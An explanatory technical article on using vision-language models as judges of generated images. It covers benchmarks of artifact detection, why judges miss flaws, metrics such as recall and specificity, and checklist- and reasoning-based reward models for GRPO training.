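# Image judges that zoom, call tools and reason before scoring: what flaws they catch, what they miss and what they cost

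## How a model judges a generated image, and why it misses flaws

Text-to-image generators such as Midjourney, FLUX and Google's Imagen turn a written prompt into a picture. Even a picture that looks like a photograph can contain an artifact, which is a visible defect produced by the generator, such as an extra finger, merged limbs or a garbled shop sign. Developers generate far more images than people can inspect, so they increasingly have vision-language models (VLMs) inspect them instead. VLMs take images and text as input and write text. A VLM that scores a generated image or picks the better of two is called a judge.

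A judge has to check whether the picture matches the prompt and whether it is free of artifacts. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about artifacts, focuses on "salient artifacts", which are defects that stand out to a human viewer, have a definite location and can be described in a sentence. Examples include wrong counts of fingers or teeth, parts that merge or separate, a single warped or smeared part, impossible bodies, and scenes that break the rules of physics, reflection or spelling. Human raters found almost all of them, but models that can describe a crowded street in detail often miss these defects.

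### From image to score

Most VLMs combine two networks. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and converts them into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens. A language model then processes the image tokens together with the text tokens, layer by layer, and predicts the next word. The number of image tokens limits how much detail reaches the language model. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper on scoring models, uses a figure of about 1,024 tokens per image, so a hand that fills one hundredth of the picture gets roughly ten.

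The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for a number and read what it writes. Jin and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 allows one or two subtle defects and a 3 means more obvious errors in the main subject. But a written number is coarse and can hide differences between images. Suppose the model gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for one image, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. Both images come out as a 4. If the developer instead multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results, the images get 3.8 and 4.2.

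A single-look judge receives the whole image once and has no tools. Some judges give a score directly, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis first. A tool-using judge can also crop the image or call other programs. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that direct scoring hides which requirements an image met and which it violated. A written analysis makes this visible but takes longer to produce.

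A judge can score each image separately (pointwise) or pick the better of two (pairwise). In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in generated images and tried four frontier models both ways. Pairwise judges missed fewer errors, but they tended to declare a winner even when the edit had made neither image worse. A pairwise verdict also can't show that both images are bad. Pairwise judging is awkward for larger groups too, since four images need six comparisons but only four pointwise scores.

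### Where developers use judges

Benchmarks use judges to rank image generators, and filters use them to remove flawed images from training sets. Best-of-N selection generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In a repair loop, the judge has to find the flaw and describe it well enough for an editing model to fix it, so correctly calling an image flawed is of little use if the judge points to the wrong hand.

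The most demanding use of a judge is as a reward model, where its verdicts are used to train another model. In online reinforcement learning, the generator makes new images at each step, and training updates it according to their rewards. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) explains that GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, so it doesn't need a separate network to estimate how good an output should be. If the judge gives four images of a woman with an umbrella rewards of 4, 4, 3 and 1, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.22. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives values, called advantages, of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training then makes the steps that led to the first two images more likely and those that led to the last one less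 likely, while limiting how much each update can change the generator. Flow-GRPO, the version for image generators, adds randomness to an otherwise deterministic sampling process so that there are different paths to compare.

Now suppose the judge missed a six-fingered hand in the second image, which deserved a 2. With rewards of 4, 2, 3 and 1, that image's advantage would have been −0.45. Because the judge missed the hand, training encouraged the image instead of penalizing it. The error also lowered the advantage of the third image, which had nothing wrong with its hands. If the judge gives all four images the same score, the group provides no training signal. Developers often combine several rewards. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), an image model, was trained with Flow-GRPO using one reward model for aesthetics and another for agreement with the prompt. An additional reward helps with hands only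 if its score depends on how they look.

### Counting hits and misses

Imagine a judge that inspects 100 images, of which 40 are flawed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed images | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Sound images | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Recall is the share of flawed images that the judge flags, here 12 of 40, or 30%. Specificity is the share of unflawed images that it leaves unflagged, 57 of 60, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are flawed, 12 of 15, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 + 0.30), or about 44%. The judge is right about 69 of the 100 images, only nine more than a judge that never flags anything.

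Precision and F1 also depend on how many flawed images the test contains. If only 10 of the 100 images were flawed, the same judge, with the same recall and specificity, would have a precision of about 40%. About two thirds of the images are flawed in the five collections that *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) assembled to test detectors of malformed people. On such a set, a judge that flags every image gets an F1 of 80%. Recall and specificity together are harder to inflate, because a judge that flags every image has a specificity of zero.

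The labels are also open to dispute. Burgess and colleagues asked ten people to look for hand defects in 600 images each, and by majority vote, they found only 62% of the defects the original annotators had marked. Small, blurred or partly hidden hands caused much of the disagreement. Salient artifacts give a cleaner test because the benchmark's makers kept only clear cases.

### Too little detail reaches the model

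A flaw can be lost when the image is encoded, before it reaches the language model. If a whole hand occupies only a few tokens, the encoding may lose the gap between two fingers, and no instruction can recover it. Crop-and-zoom addresses this by cutting out the region, enlarging it and giving it to the model as an additional image.

Burgess and colleagues suggest that artifacts are hard to detect partly because they are small. Their system checks for each kind of defect separately. To check for human defects, it finds each person, crops the image around them and gives the model both the crop and the original. This setup alone raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.17 to 0.27 for GPT-4o. The crops don't account for all of that gain, because the model also answers a narrower question in each check.

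Giving a model more pixels does not always make it more accurate. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models of the time to count parts of familiar things that the researchers had altered. Accuracy was 18% for logos on shoes and under 1% for logos on cars, a gap the researchers tentatively attributed to the smaller size of car logos. Yet accuracy barely changed when they supplied their images at three resolutions, with the longer side at 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels, so something other than resolution was causing errors.

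### The model answers from expectation

When asked to count the legs of a chicken pictured with three, the models in Vo and colleagues' study usually answered "two". They scored 100% on unaltered subjects but averaged 17% on altered ones, where about 76% of their answers matched the usual fact. The vision encoders may still have captured the correct number, since a simple classifier trained on their output could identify the number of legs with 95% accuracy. A judge that works this way would report five fingers on a hand however many the image shows, or read "COFFEE" on a sign that says "COEFEE".

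Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked inside ten open models to find where visual evidence is overridden. They used pictures such as a blue banana, which a model may call yellow. Simple classifiers could recover the pictured colour from early layers about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. The margin between "blue" and "yellow" in the last layer predicted the answer much better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.20 for the strength of the early colour signal. The researchers then replaced the internal values from the blue-banana run with those from an ordinary banana, and 60 to 84% of the answers flipped from the colour in the picture to the usual one. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. So the visual information is present and can determine the answer, but it does not always do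 so.

How far this applies to judging is less certain, because the ten models are mostly older ones and the colour of a banana is a much coarser detail than the join between two fingers. It is also unclear whether larger models have less of this problem. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests, the larger version of InternVL2 followed the image in 87% of colour conflicts, against 58% for the smaller one. But Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two other open model families did worse on their altered images.

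Outside tools are the natural remedy, because a program that boxes every leg or transcribes a sign letter by letter can supply evidence that does not pass through the same language model. Vo and colleagues offer some indirect support, since models trained specifically to count reached 36% on their test, about twice the average of the five general models. But tools can help only when the model uses them, and OpenAI's o4-mini, when given tools, used them on only about 30% of the questions and gained two percentage points.

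Besides showing more detail, crops may help by removing cues for what the model expects to see. When Vo and colleagues removed the background around the altered objects, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. A crop that cuts away the rest of the chicken removes some of the cues for "two legs".

### The model is reluctant to flag

The last possibility is that the model detects something odd but still reports no flaw, because its threshold for reporting one is high. This reluctance typically produces good precision but poor recall. Burgess and colleagues found this pattern in untuned models. GPT-4o, for example, was right in 81% of the cases it flagged but caught only 14% of the flawed images.

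The better evidence comes from asking the same model about a flaw in two ways. Zhang and colleagues asked four separate questions about each flawed image: whether it contains a salient artifact and, if there is one, which part of the scene it affects, which box contains it and which description fits it. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, answered the last three correctly for 28% of the flawed images. For more than half of those, or about 15% of all the flawed images, it had still answered that there was no artifact. Guessing would get all three right less than 1% of the time. The answer options give hints, so the model may have noticed some of these flaws only once the questions pointed to them. Khan and colleagues found a milder version of the same gap, in which a judge names an error in its written justification but leaves the score unchanged.

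Labelled examples and changed instructions can make a model flag more flaws. Burgess and colleagues put example images with their labels into the prompt and had a language model rewrite the instructions. The rewritten instructions tended to require confidence before flagging anything, but the opposite advice worked better. For GPT-4o, examples and new instructions raised F1 from 0.17 to 0.74 without crops or separate checks, while crops and separate checks alone raised it by only 0.10. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were 0.26 from examples and new instructions and 0.15 from crops and separate checks. Some of the improvement probably comes from teaching the model what the annotators counted as a defect, rather than from lowering its threshold for flagging one. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

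The same treatment does little when the problem is expectation. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini examples of animals with the wrong number of legs, but this did not help, and the model sometimes responded that the labels might be wrong. Telling models to double-check or to rely only on the image improved results only slightly. The main practical reason to distinguish the causes is that rewriting the prompt will help little if the problem is expectation, and increasing the resolution will help little if the problem is reluctance.

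It is difficult to tell from the verdict alone why a judge missed a flaw. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines tests that change an image so that the correct verdict flips, then check whether the judge's verdict flips too. If it does not, the judge may have failed to register the change, or expectation may have overridden it; researchers still dispute which is more common. A developer can learn more by varying the question or enlarging part of the image. If the judge reports no flaws but then correctly answers "which hand is malformed?", this suggests that it had detected the flaw but not reported it. A verdict that changes when the region is enlarged suggests that detail had been lost or that the surroundings had misled the model. Showing directly that expectation overrode the image requires access to the model's internal values, which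 the companies behind the strongest closed models do not provide.

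## Measuring what a judge misses in a single look

A developer who wants a better judge should first find out what the current one misses. This takes a set of images whose flaws people have already located and a set of similar images without flaws. If the two sets weren't similar, a judge could do well by flagging, say, every crowded scene. The judge should also have to locate and describe each flaw, since it can flag a flawed image for an unrelated reason.

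Zhang and colleagues built SalArt-VQA in this way. It has 950 images, half of them flawed, and 3,681 multiple-choice questions. The researchers found 356 of the flawed images by searching about 13,000 pictures, mostly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein]. The prompts contained no requests for defects, but they favoured scenes in which generators often fail, such as crossed limbs, reflections and people half hidden behind barriers. The researchers paired each of these images with a sound counterpart, a real photograph with similar content. They made the other 119 flawed images by using an editing model to redraw a small part of the body, such as a hand, a foot or part of a face, in an ordinary generated picture. Annotators kept the result if it contained one clear defect, and the unedited picture is its sound counterpart.

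The benchmark has four questions: whether an image contains a salient artifact, which named region it is in, which box marks it and which description fits it. The last three each offer four options and "none of these", which is the right answer for every image without such an artifact. The wrong options are plausible, such as extra fingers on the left hand when the defect is on the right. Guessing gets all four answers right 0.4% of the time. The researchers sent each question separately so that no answer could influence another. They left out the yes-or-no question for the 119 unedited images, which might contain other small flaws.

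Three human raters flagged every flawed image and left 99.5% of the photographs unflagged. Their scores are this high partly because the benchmark only included items that three reviewers agreed on. But that agreement also makes ambiguous images a poor explanation for a model's errors.

### Recall and specificity pull apart

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, six of which are in the table. They tested the closed models in April 2026. Specificity here is the share of real photographs that a model did not flag.

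| Model | Recall | Specificity | F1 | All four answers right on flawed images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 84.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 82.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 64.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 96.6% | 49.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 8.9% | 1.9% |

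Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged almost every flawed image, but also half of the photographs. GPT-5.4 never flagged a photograph and missed more than 95% of the flaws. Sixteen of the 20 models flagged fewer than half of the flawed images.

Different thresholds for flagging explain some of this, but the models also differ in how well they tell flawed images from unflawed ones. Flash Lite and Gemma-4-31B have nearly the same recall, yet Flash Lite's specificity is 25 points higher. Flash Lite also has a higher F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger model in its family.

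Ranking the judges by recall alone would put Gemini 3.1 Pro first. Accuracy can be just as misleading when most images have no flaws. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, 50 of them flawed, and each judge has the same recall and specificity as in the test.

| Judge | Flaws caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | – |
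| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 0 | 97.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42 | 64 | 92.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 472 | 52.7% | 10% |

GPT-5.4 has higher accuracy than Flash Lite, although it catches two flaws and Flash Lite catches 42. Flash Lite also flags 64 sound images, so which judge is best depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone filtering cheap images may accept discarding those 64 to remove the 42 flawed ones. In a repair loop, each false alarm would make an editing model alter a sound image.

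The specificities in these tables are probably too high, because they were measured on photographs and a judge works on generated images. The instructions told the models to treat real photographs as free of artifacts, so recognizing a photograph was enough to get the answer right. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly chose "none of these" for all three follow-up questions on 96% of the photographs, but on less than 1% of the unedited generated pictures. Nobody asked it the yes-or-no question about those pictures, so its specificity on generated images is unknown, but I would not expect it to be 100%. A developer can measure it by having people pick out images without flaws from the generator's output and running the judge on them.

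### Flagging the image but not finding the flaw

Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall falls from 99.4% to 53.3% when all four answers have to be right. On 18.9% of the flawed images, it flagged the image but chose the wrong description of the defect. On another 27.2%, it flagged the image and chose the right description but got the region, the box or both wrong.

The all-four score is strict, because a model that answered each follow-up question correctly 81% of the time would get all three right on only 53% of images if its errors were independent. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarms suggest that its "yes" is weak evidence that it has seen the flaw. On 5.5% of the flawed images, it answered "yes" and then got all three follow-up questions wrong.

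Some of the location errors may come from confusing left and right. SalArt-VQA names body parts by the subject's own left and right, so the right hand of someone facing the camera usually appears on the left of the picture. A model could find a malformed right hand but call it the left hand. This may explain some of the 10.7% of flawed images on which Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right box but the wrong named region, but it can't explain the 15.4% on which it chose the right region but the wrong box.

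A fluent description of a defect is also weak evidence that the judge saw it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the description question without an image and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32% of the time and otherwise picked one of the usual answers. Claude's answers matched the correct ones on only 20% of the images, so the options alone did not reveal the correct answer.

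### Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL

Alibaba offers its open model Qwen3-VL in "instruct" versions, which answer directly, and "thinking" versions, which reason first. Zhang and colleagues tested both at three sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Size | Version | Recall | Specificity | All four answers right on flawed images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B | Instruct | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
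| 8B | Thinking | 3.8% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| 30B | Instruct | 18.3% | 97.5% | 2.7% |
| 30B | Thinking | 22.5% | 89.9% | 1.5% |
| 235B | Instruct | 1.5% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 235B | Thinking | 7.8% | 96.9% | 1.3% |

The thinking versions flagged more flawed images at every size, but they also flagged more photographs. For the 30B model, precision fell from 91% to 75%. The share of flawed images with four right answers stayed close to chance. So thinking seems mainly to make the models flag more readily, with little sign of better perception. Larger models were not consistently better either, as the 30B models caught far more flaws than the 235B ones.

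### Which flaws the models miss

Zhang and colleagues also broke down the all-four score by type of flaw. In the table, "anatomy" includes extra or missing limbs, "joins" are parts that merge or separate, and the last column covers impossible physics, impossible reflections and garbled text.

| Model | Anatomy | Joins | Malformed part | Physics, reflections, text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 62.4% | 42.4% | 64.1% |
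| Gemma-4-31B | 35.0% | 34.4% | 25.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.6% | 13.6% | 5.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7% | 13.6% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 7.7% |

Four of the six models did best on physics, reflections and text and worst on malformed parts, possibly because a misspelled sign breaks a rule the model can put into words, while a smeared hand just looks wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 shows the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty holds for every model. Some of the groups are also small. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a total of 39 images, and if so, four images would change a score by about ten points.

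The breakdown has no column for wrong counts, such as extra fingers, but the other columns allow a rough estimate. The four types appear to account for 366 of the 475 flawed images, which leaves 109 with wrong counts or defects that fit no type. On those 109, Gemini 3.1 Pro got all four answers right about 48% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 about 11% and GPT-5.4 never.

Combining the models would have limited benefit, because for 148 of the 475 flawed images, none of the 20 models got all four answers right.

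### Does the score fall when the image gets worse?

In practice, a judge usually has to give a score or pick a winner without a list of possible defects. To test this directly, Khan and colleagues took 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks and generated an image for each with Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote instructions for adding a particular error, and the image model made the edit. Human annotators checked the results and kept 1,844 images with subtle but real errors of 21 kinds, including swapped objects, wrong positions, shadows that point towards the light and misspelled signs. Another 519 edits were harmless and should not have affected the verdict.

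A pointwise judge missed an error if its score stayed the same after the edit. A pairwise judge missed it if it did not pick the original image as better. When a judge scored the edited image with the original as a reference, a perfect score counted as a miss. In some runs the judge gave one overall verdict, and in others it also judged aspects such as accuracy and image quality separately. The table shows the share of real errors each judge missed.

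| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pointwise, overall | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Pointwise, by aspect | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Pointwise, with reference | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Pairwise, overall | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Pairwise, by aspect | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 caught nearly half of the errors here when giving an overall score, compared with under 5% of the salient artifacts on SalArt-VQA. The two tests involve different errors and different standards for catching one. A judge can lower an overall score without having to say that the image is defective.

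These results are less reassuring because harmless edits also changed the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score changed for 54% of the real errors and 45% of the harmless edits, so much of the change had little to do with the planted error. Judging by aspect makes this worse, because an error counts as caught if any relevant score changes, and more scores mean more chances for a change. With pairwise judging by aspect, the most sensitive method, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict stayed the same for only 14% of the harmless edits. Some of its success on real errors may come from noticing other traces of the edit. It might also have had an advantage because it wrote the editing instructions.

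Impossible physics and broken cause and effect were the hardest errors for both pointwise and pairwise judges. Several models did best on a similar category in SalArt-VQA, but its answer options hint at the defect, whereas these judges had to notice it unprompted. Khan and colleagues also included errors that require reasoning about the prompt, such as ice that should have melted.

More reasoning did not reliably help. The main results used the highest reasoning setting available, but in a comparison of settings, pointwise judges of images did best at medium and pairwise judges at low or medium.

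### From GPT-4V to GPT-6 Astra

Researchers were testing GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model, as a judge in 2023, the year it came out. Two benchmarks from 2024, MLLM-as-a-Judge and MJ-Bench, helped establish the judging methods that Khan and colleagues later tested. Most of this early work measured how well a judge's verdicts agreed with people's, which is a reasonable check on rankings but a weak test of whether the judge notices particular flaws. A judge and a person may both prefer the prettier of two pictures even if only the person noticed the extra finger in the other one.

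Neither SalArt-VQA nor Khan and colleagues' test includes GPT-4V, so neither compares it directly with the models of 2026. The closest available comparison is GPT-4o, from 2024, which caught 14% of flawed images in the ArtifactLens tests. The images and instructions were different, so GPT-5.4's 4.6% on SalArt-VQA does not prove that OpenAI's models got worse. But it shows that they still rarely flag flaws after two years of otherwise rapid progress.

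The models of late 2025 were much better at recognizing what an image contains than at judging how well it was made. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models and five human experts on images from 22 generators. On questions about content, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87 to 91%, while the best expert scored 81%. On counting, Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts and the other two scored lower, but the test had only about 26 counting questions. On defects introduced by the generator, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored about 65%, roughly the same as the experts, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52%. MiniCPM-V 4.5, a much smaller open model, scored 77%. The experts' low scores suggest that many of these questions had no clear answer.

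Zhao and colleagues also found signs that models report what is typical instead of what an image shows. For each question, they recorded what the image showed and what its prompt had asked for, but hid the prompt from the models. When the two differed, average accuracy was about ten points lower, and 89% of the wrong answers matched the prompt. Prompts often ask for typical content, so a model that defaults to the typical would make this mistake. The researchers caution that these images may also have been harder for other reasons. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found a related error in ten leading models, which often reported that an essential part of an object was visible after the researchers had removed it.

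By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost no salient artifacts, but it raised many false alarms. Published tests of flaw-finding do not yet seem to cover the models released since mid-2026. The best available substitute is *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on general vision tasks. The six include Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can be linked to the earlier ones.

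| Skill | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading text | 93.8 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial relations in 2D | 84.2 | 79.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting | 78.5 | 69.6 | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Telling fine details apart | 69.5 | 70.0 | 86.1 | 96.5 |

GPT-6 Astra has reached human level at reading text and judging where things are in a picture, so it should miss fewer garbled signs and misplaced objects. It is still well behind people at counting and telling fine details apart, both needed to inspect a hand. These scores measure what the models can perceive when asked the right question, not whether GPT-6 Astra is still as unlikely as GPT-5.4 to report a flaw.

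Image generators are also improving, and a judge's results on one generator may not carry over to the next. The clearest evidence comes from a different task, telling generated images from real photographs. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models in June and July 2026 and found that the best of them beat people, though their confidence was less well calibrated. But the portraits were a year old by then. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four somewhat older models detected an average of only 5.9% of the images made by Gemini 3 Pro Image, compared with more than half of those from two weaker generators. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), which tested faces, six detectors recognized 81% of the images from Flux.2 Pro but only 50% of those from Gemini 3, no better than chance.

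A generated image can be free of visible flaws, so a low detection rate does not show that the judges missed any. But a developer can't rely on a score measured on another generator's images. SalArt-VQA's flawed images come mainly from three generators, and a newer one may produce subtler flaws. The safest test uses images from the generator whose output the judge will inspect, and the developer should repeat it whenever that generator changes substantially.

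## Making the judge reason or answer a checklist before it scores

The easiest way to change a judge is to make it write out its reasoning or answer a checklist before it scores. This requires only a new instruction or some training, with no extra pixels or outside programs. A judge that has to answer "are the hands well formed?" must address the hands, so it may report a flaw that it detected but would otherwise have left out. Writing can't recover detail that was lost when the image was encoded, though.

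### Three procedures for one prompt

With free written reasoning, the judge describes the picture in its own words and then scores it. If the prompt was "a barista holding up three fingers beside a chalkboard that reads OPEN LATE", the judge may praise the warm light and confirm the sign without mentioning the hand, because nothing in its instructions tells it to check the hand.

A fixed checklist uses the same questions for every image, such as whether the anatomy is correct, the text is legible and the lighting suits the scene. It makes the judge check a hand's anatomy, but not whether the hand is holding up three fingers when the prompt calls for that. The checklist also needs a "not applicable" answer for cases such as anatomy in a landscape.

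To make a prompt-specific checklist, a language model reads the prompt and writes the questions. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini propose criteria several times, pool them and keep the ten most relevant. The same model then scored each image 1 or 0 on every criterion. For the barista, the list would probably include questions about the three fingers, the wording on the board and the board's position. It would cover whether the hand is well formed only if the model wrote a question about that.

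A judge can answer a checklist without writing out its reasoning. For *Lens* (2026), an image generator, GPT-4.1-mini checked one criterion at a time and returned only a 1 or a 0. Other judges combine a checklist with a long analysis, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped.

### Turning the answers into a score

Suppose image A matches the prompt but has a malformed hand. In image B the hand is fine, but the chalkboard hangs across the room and the lighting is harsh.

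| Question | Image A | Image B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Is there a barista? | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a chalkboard? | 1 | 1 |
| Is the chalkboard beside the barista? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it read OPEN LATE? | 1 | 1 |
| Are exactly three fingers raised? | 1 | 1 |
| Are the hands well formed? | 0 | 1 |
| Is the face well formed? | 1 | 1 |
| Does the lighting suit the scene? | 1 | 0 |

The winner depends on how the developer combines these answers.

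| Rule | Image A | Image B | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.75 | A |
| Weighted mean, hands count three times | 0.70 | 0.80 | B |
| Zero for any failure | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Zero for a malformed body, otherwise the mean | 0 | 0.75 | B |

Feng and colleagues take an unweighted mean of the checklist scores, so a malformed hand lowers the result no more than harsh lighting does. The more requirements a prompt has, the less the hand affects the score. Giving zero for any failure avoids this, but with a long checklist nearly every image will fail something and score zero, and a group of identical scores gives GRPO no training signal.

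The plain mean can still be a useful reward. Feng and colleagues used it to train a generator built on the 3.8-billion-parameter language model Phi-3. The generator's score on GenEval, which uses object detectors to check for the requested content, rose from 0.76 to 0.85, while the best of six other rewards reached 0.81. Its counting score rose from 0.46 to 0.61, but counting did not improve with a smaller generator. GenEval does not check whether hands are well formed, so these results don't show whether the reward reduces artifacts.

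*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that adds a checklist to a model that predicts human preferences. The team, mainly from Arena, which runs a public leaderboard for AI models, reports that a simple weighted average of different rewards trains generators poorly. The checklist is a tree, so if the image has no barista, questions about the barista's fingers no longer apply. A separate list penalizes unrequested additions, but only when the prompt calls for a literal reading. For example, an extra figure would count against a product photo but not against "a country road in an Impressionist style".

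They also use a veto, because generators learn to exploit the preference model, for example by adding garbled text that nobody asked for. If a detector finds such an exploit, a preference reward of +1.2 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.5 doesn't change. An image without the exploit earns nothing extra, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check. The full recipe raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, though this doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

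Having a program compute the score also prevents the mismatch that Khan and colleagues found between a judge's justification and its score. If the program averages the checklist items, a failed item always lowers the score, provided the judge marks it as failed.

### Training a judge to reason

*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UnifiedReward-Think, an early attempt to train image judges to reason at length. The model started as UnifiedReward, a judge that answers directly or with a short explanation. It first learned to imitate analyses by GPT-4o. It then generated its own analyses of a larger set of examples and was trained on those that reached the correct verdict. The last stage used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the examples it had got wrong, with rewards for a correct format and a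 correct verdict.

Accuracy on pairs of generated images from the GenAI-Bench benchmark fell from 70.9% to 68.6% after the imitation stage, then rose to 72.0% and finally 72.5%. With written reasoning switched off, the finished judge still scored 71.9%, so about 1.0 of the 1.6 points gained came from the training and did not depend on writing an analysis for each image. Accuracy rose more, from 67.5% to 73.8%, when the judge compared text answers to questions about images.

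The Thinking Reward Model (TRM), which Bai and colleagues built from Qwen3.5-9B, combines reasoning with a checklist. For each image, it writes 8 to 14 yes-or-no criteria, including two or three on aesthetics and two or three on technical quality, which covers anatomy. It answers each one, counting doubtful cases as failures, and then scores the image from 0 to 10. It is supposed to base the score mainly on these answers, but it may also consider problems that the list left out. Because the model chooses the score itself, an error can still fail to lower it.

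TRM writes the criteria with the image as input, so it can add a question about an odd-looking hand. But it may judge two images of the barista by different questions, and a flaw it doesn't detect at this stage may never get its own question.

Bai and colleagues trained TRM on about 20,000 generated and 28,000 edited images, some of them chosen for malformed hands and bodies. Another model drafted the criteria, answers and scores, and human experts reviewed and corrected them. The researchers then trained TRM on about 4,000 pairs of images in which one was better. TRM scored each image eight times without seeing the other. Training rewarded a score for the better image if it was above the worse image's average by a small margin, and a score for the worse image if it was below the better image's average by the same margin. A wider gap did not increase the reward. When the researchers tried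 a reward that grew with the gap, the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale.

The table shows how often TRM agreed with human preferences on two sets of image pairs, GenAI-T2I and MMRB2-T2I. The main results leave out pairs the judge scored equally, while the last two columns count each of those pairs as half right.

| Judge | GenAI, no ties | MMRB2, no ties | GenAI, ties half right | MMRB2, ties half right |
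|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 58.9% | 59.4% | 54.6% | 53.5% |
| TRM, after the 48,000 examples | 70.1% | 65.8% | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| TRM, after the preference pairs | 71.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 63.9% |

The untrained model tied on 57% of the MMRB2 pairs and TRM on 21%, so part of the improvement comes from TRM giving fewer ties. Bai and colleagues also list the untrained model at 66.1% and 64.5%, apparently when it was given both images at once. On MMRB2, that is slightly better than TRM's 63.9% with ties included. Gemini 3 Pro reached 73.1% and 74.4%.

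Bai and colleagues compare training stages, preference rewards and rival reward models, but they do not train a judge on the same images and scores without the checklist, so the gain might come mostly from the expert-corrected scores.

Used as a reward, TRM improved all three image generators tested. On GenEval, BAGEL rose from 0.86 to 0.89, FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.73 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.66 to 0.72. On short prompts from TIIF, a test of following instructions, the gains were 5 to 7 points, and BAGEL scored 3 points higher with TRM than with AlphaGRPO, a rival method. These benchmarks mostly measure how well images follow the prompt. The editing benchmarks also score visual quality, which rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale for five editing models.

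### Asking every image the same 56 questions

Alibaba's Q-Judger reasons first and then fills in a fixed checklist of 56 items, marking each one 0 for a clear defect, 1 for a pass, 2 for excellence, or "not applicable". Li, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Qwen-Image-Bench*) trained it on more than 130,000 prompt-image pairs that 80 art-school graduates had labelled, with at least three reviewing each pair.

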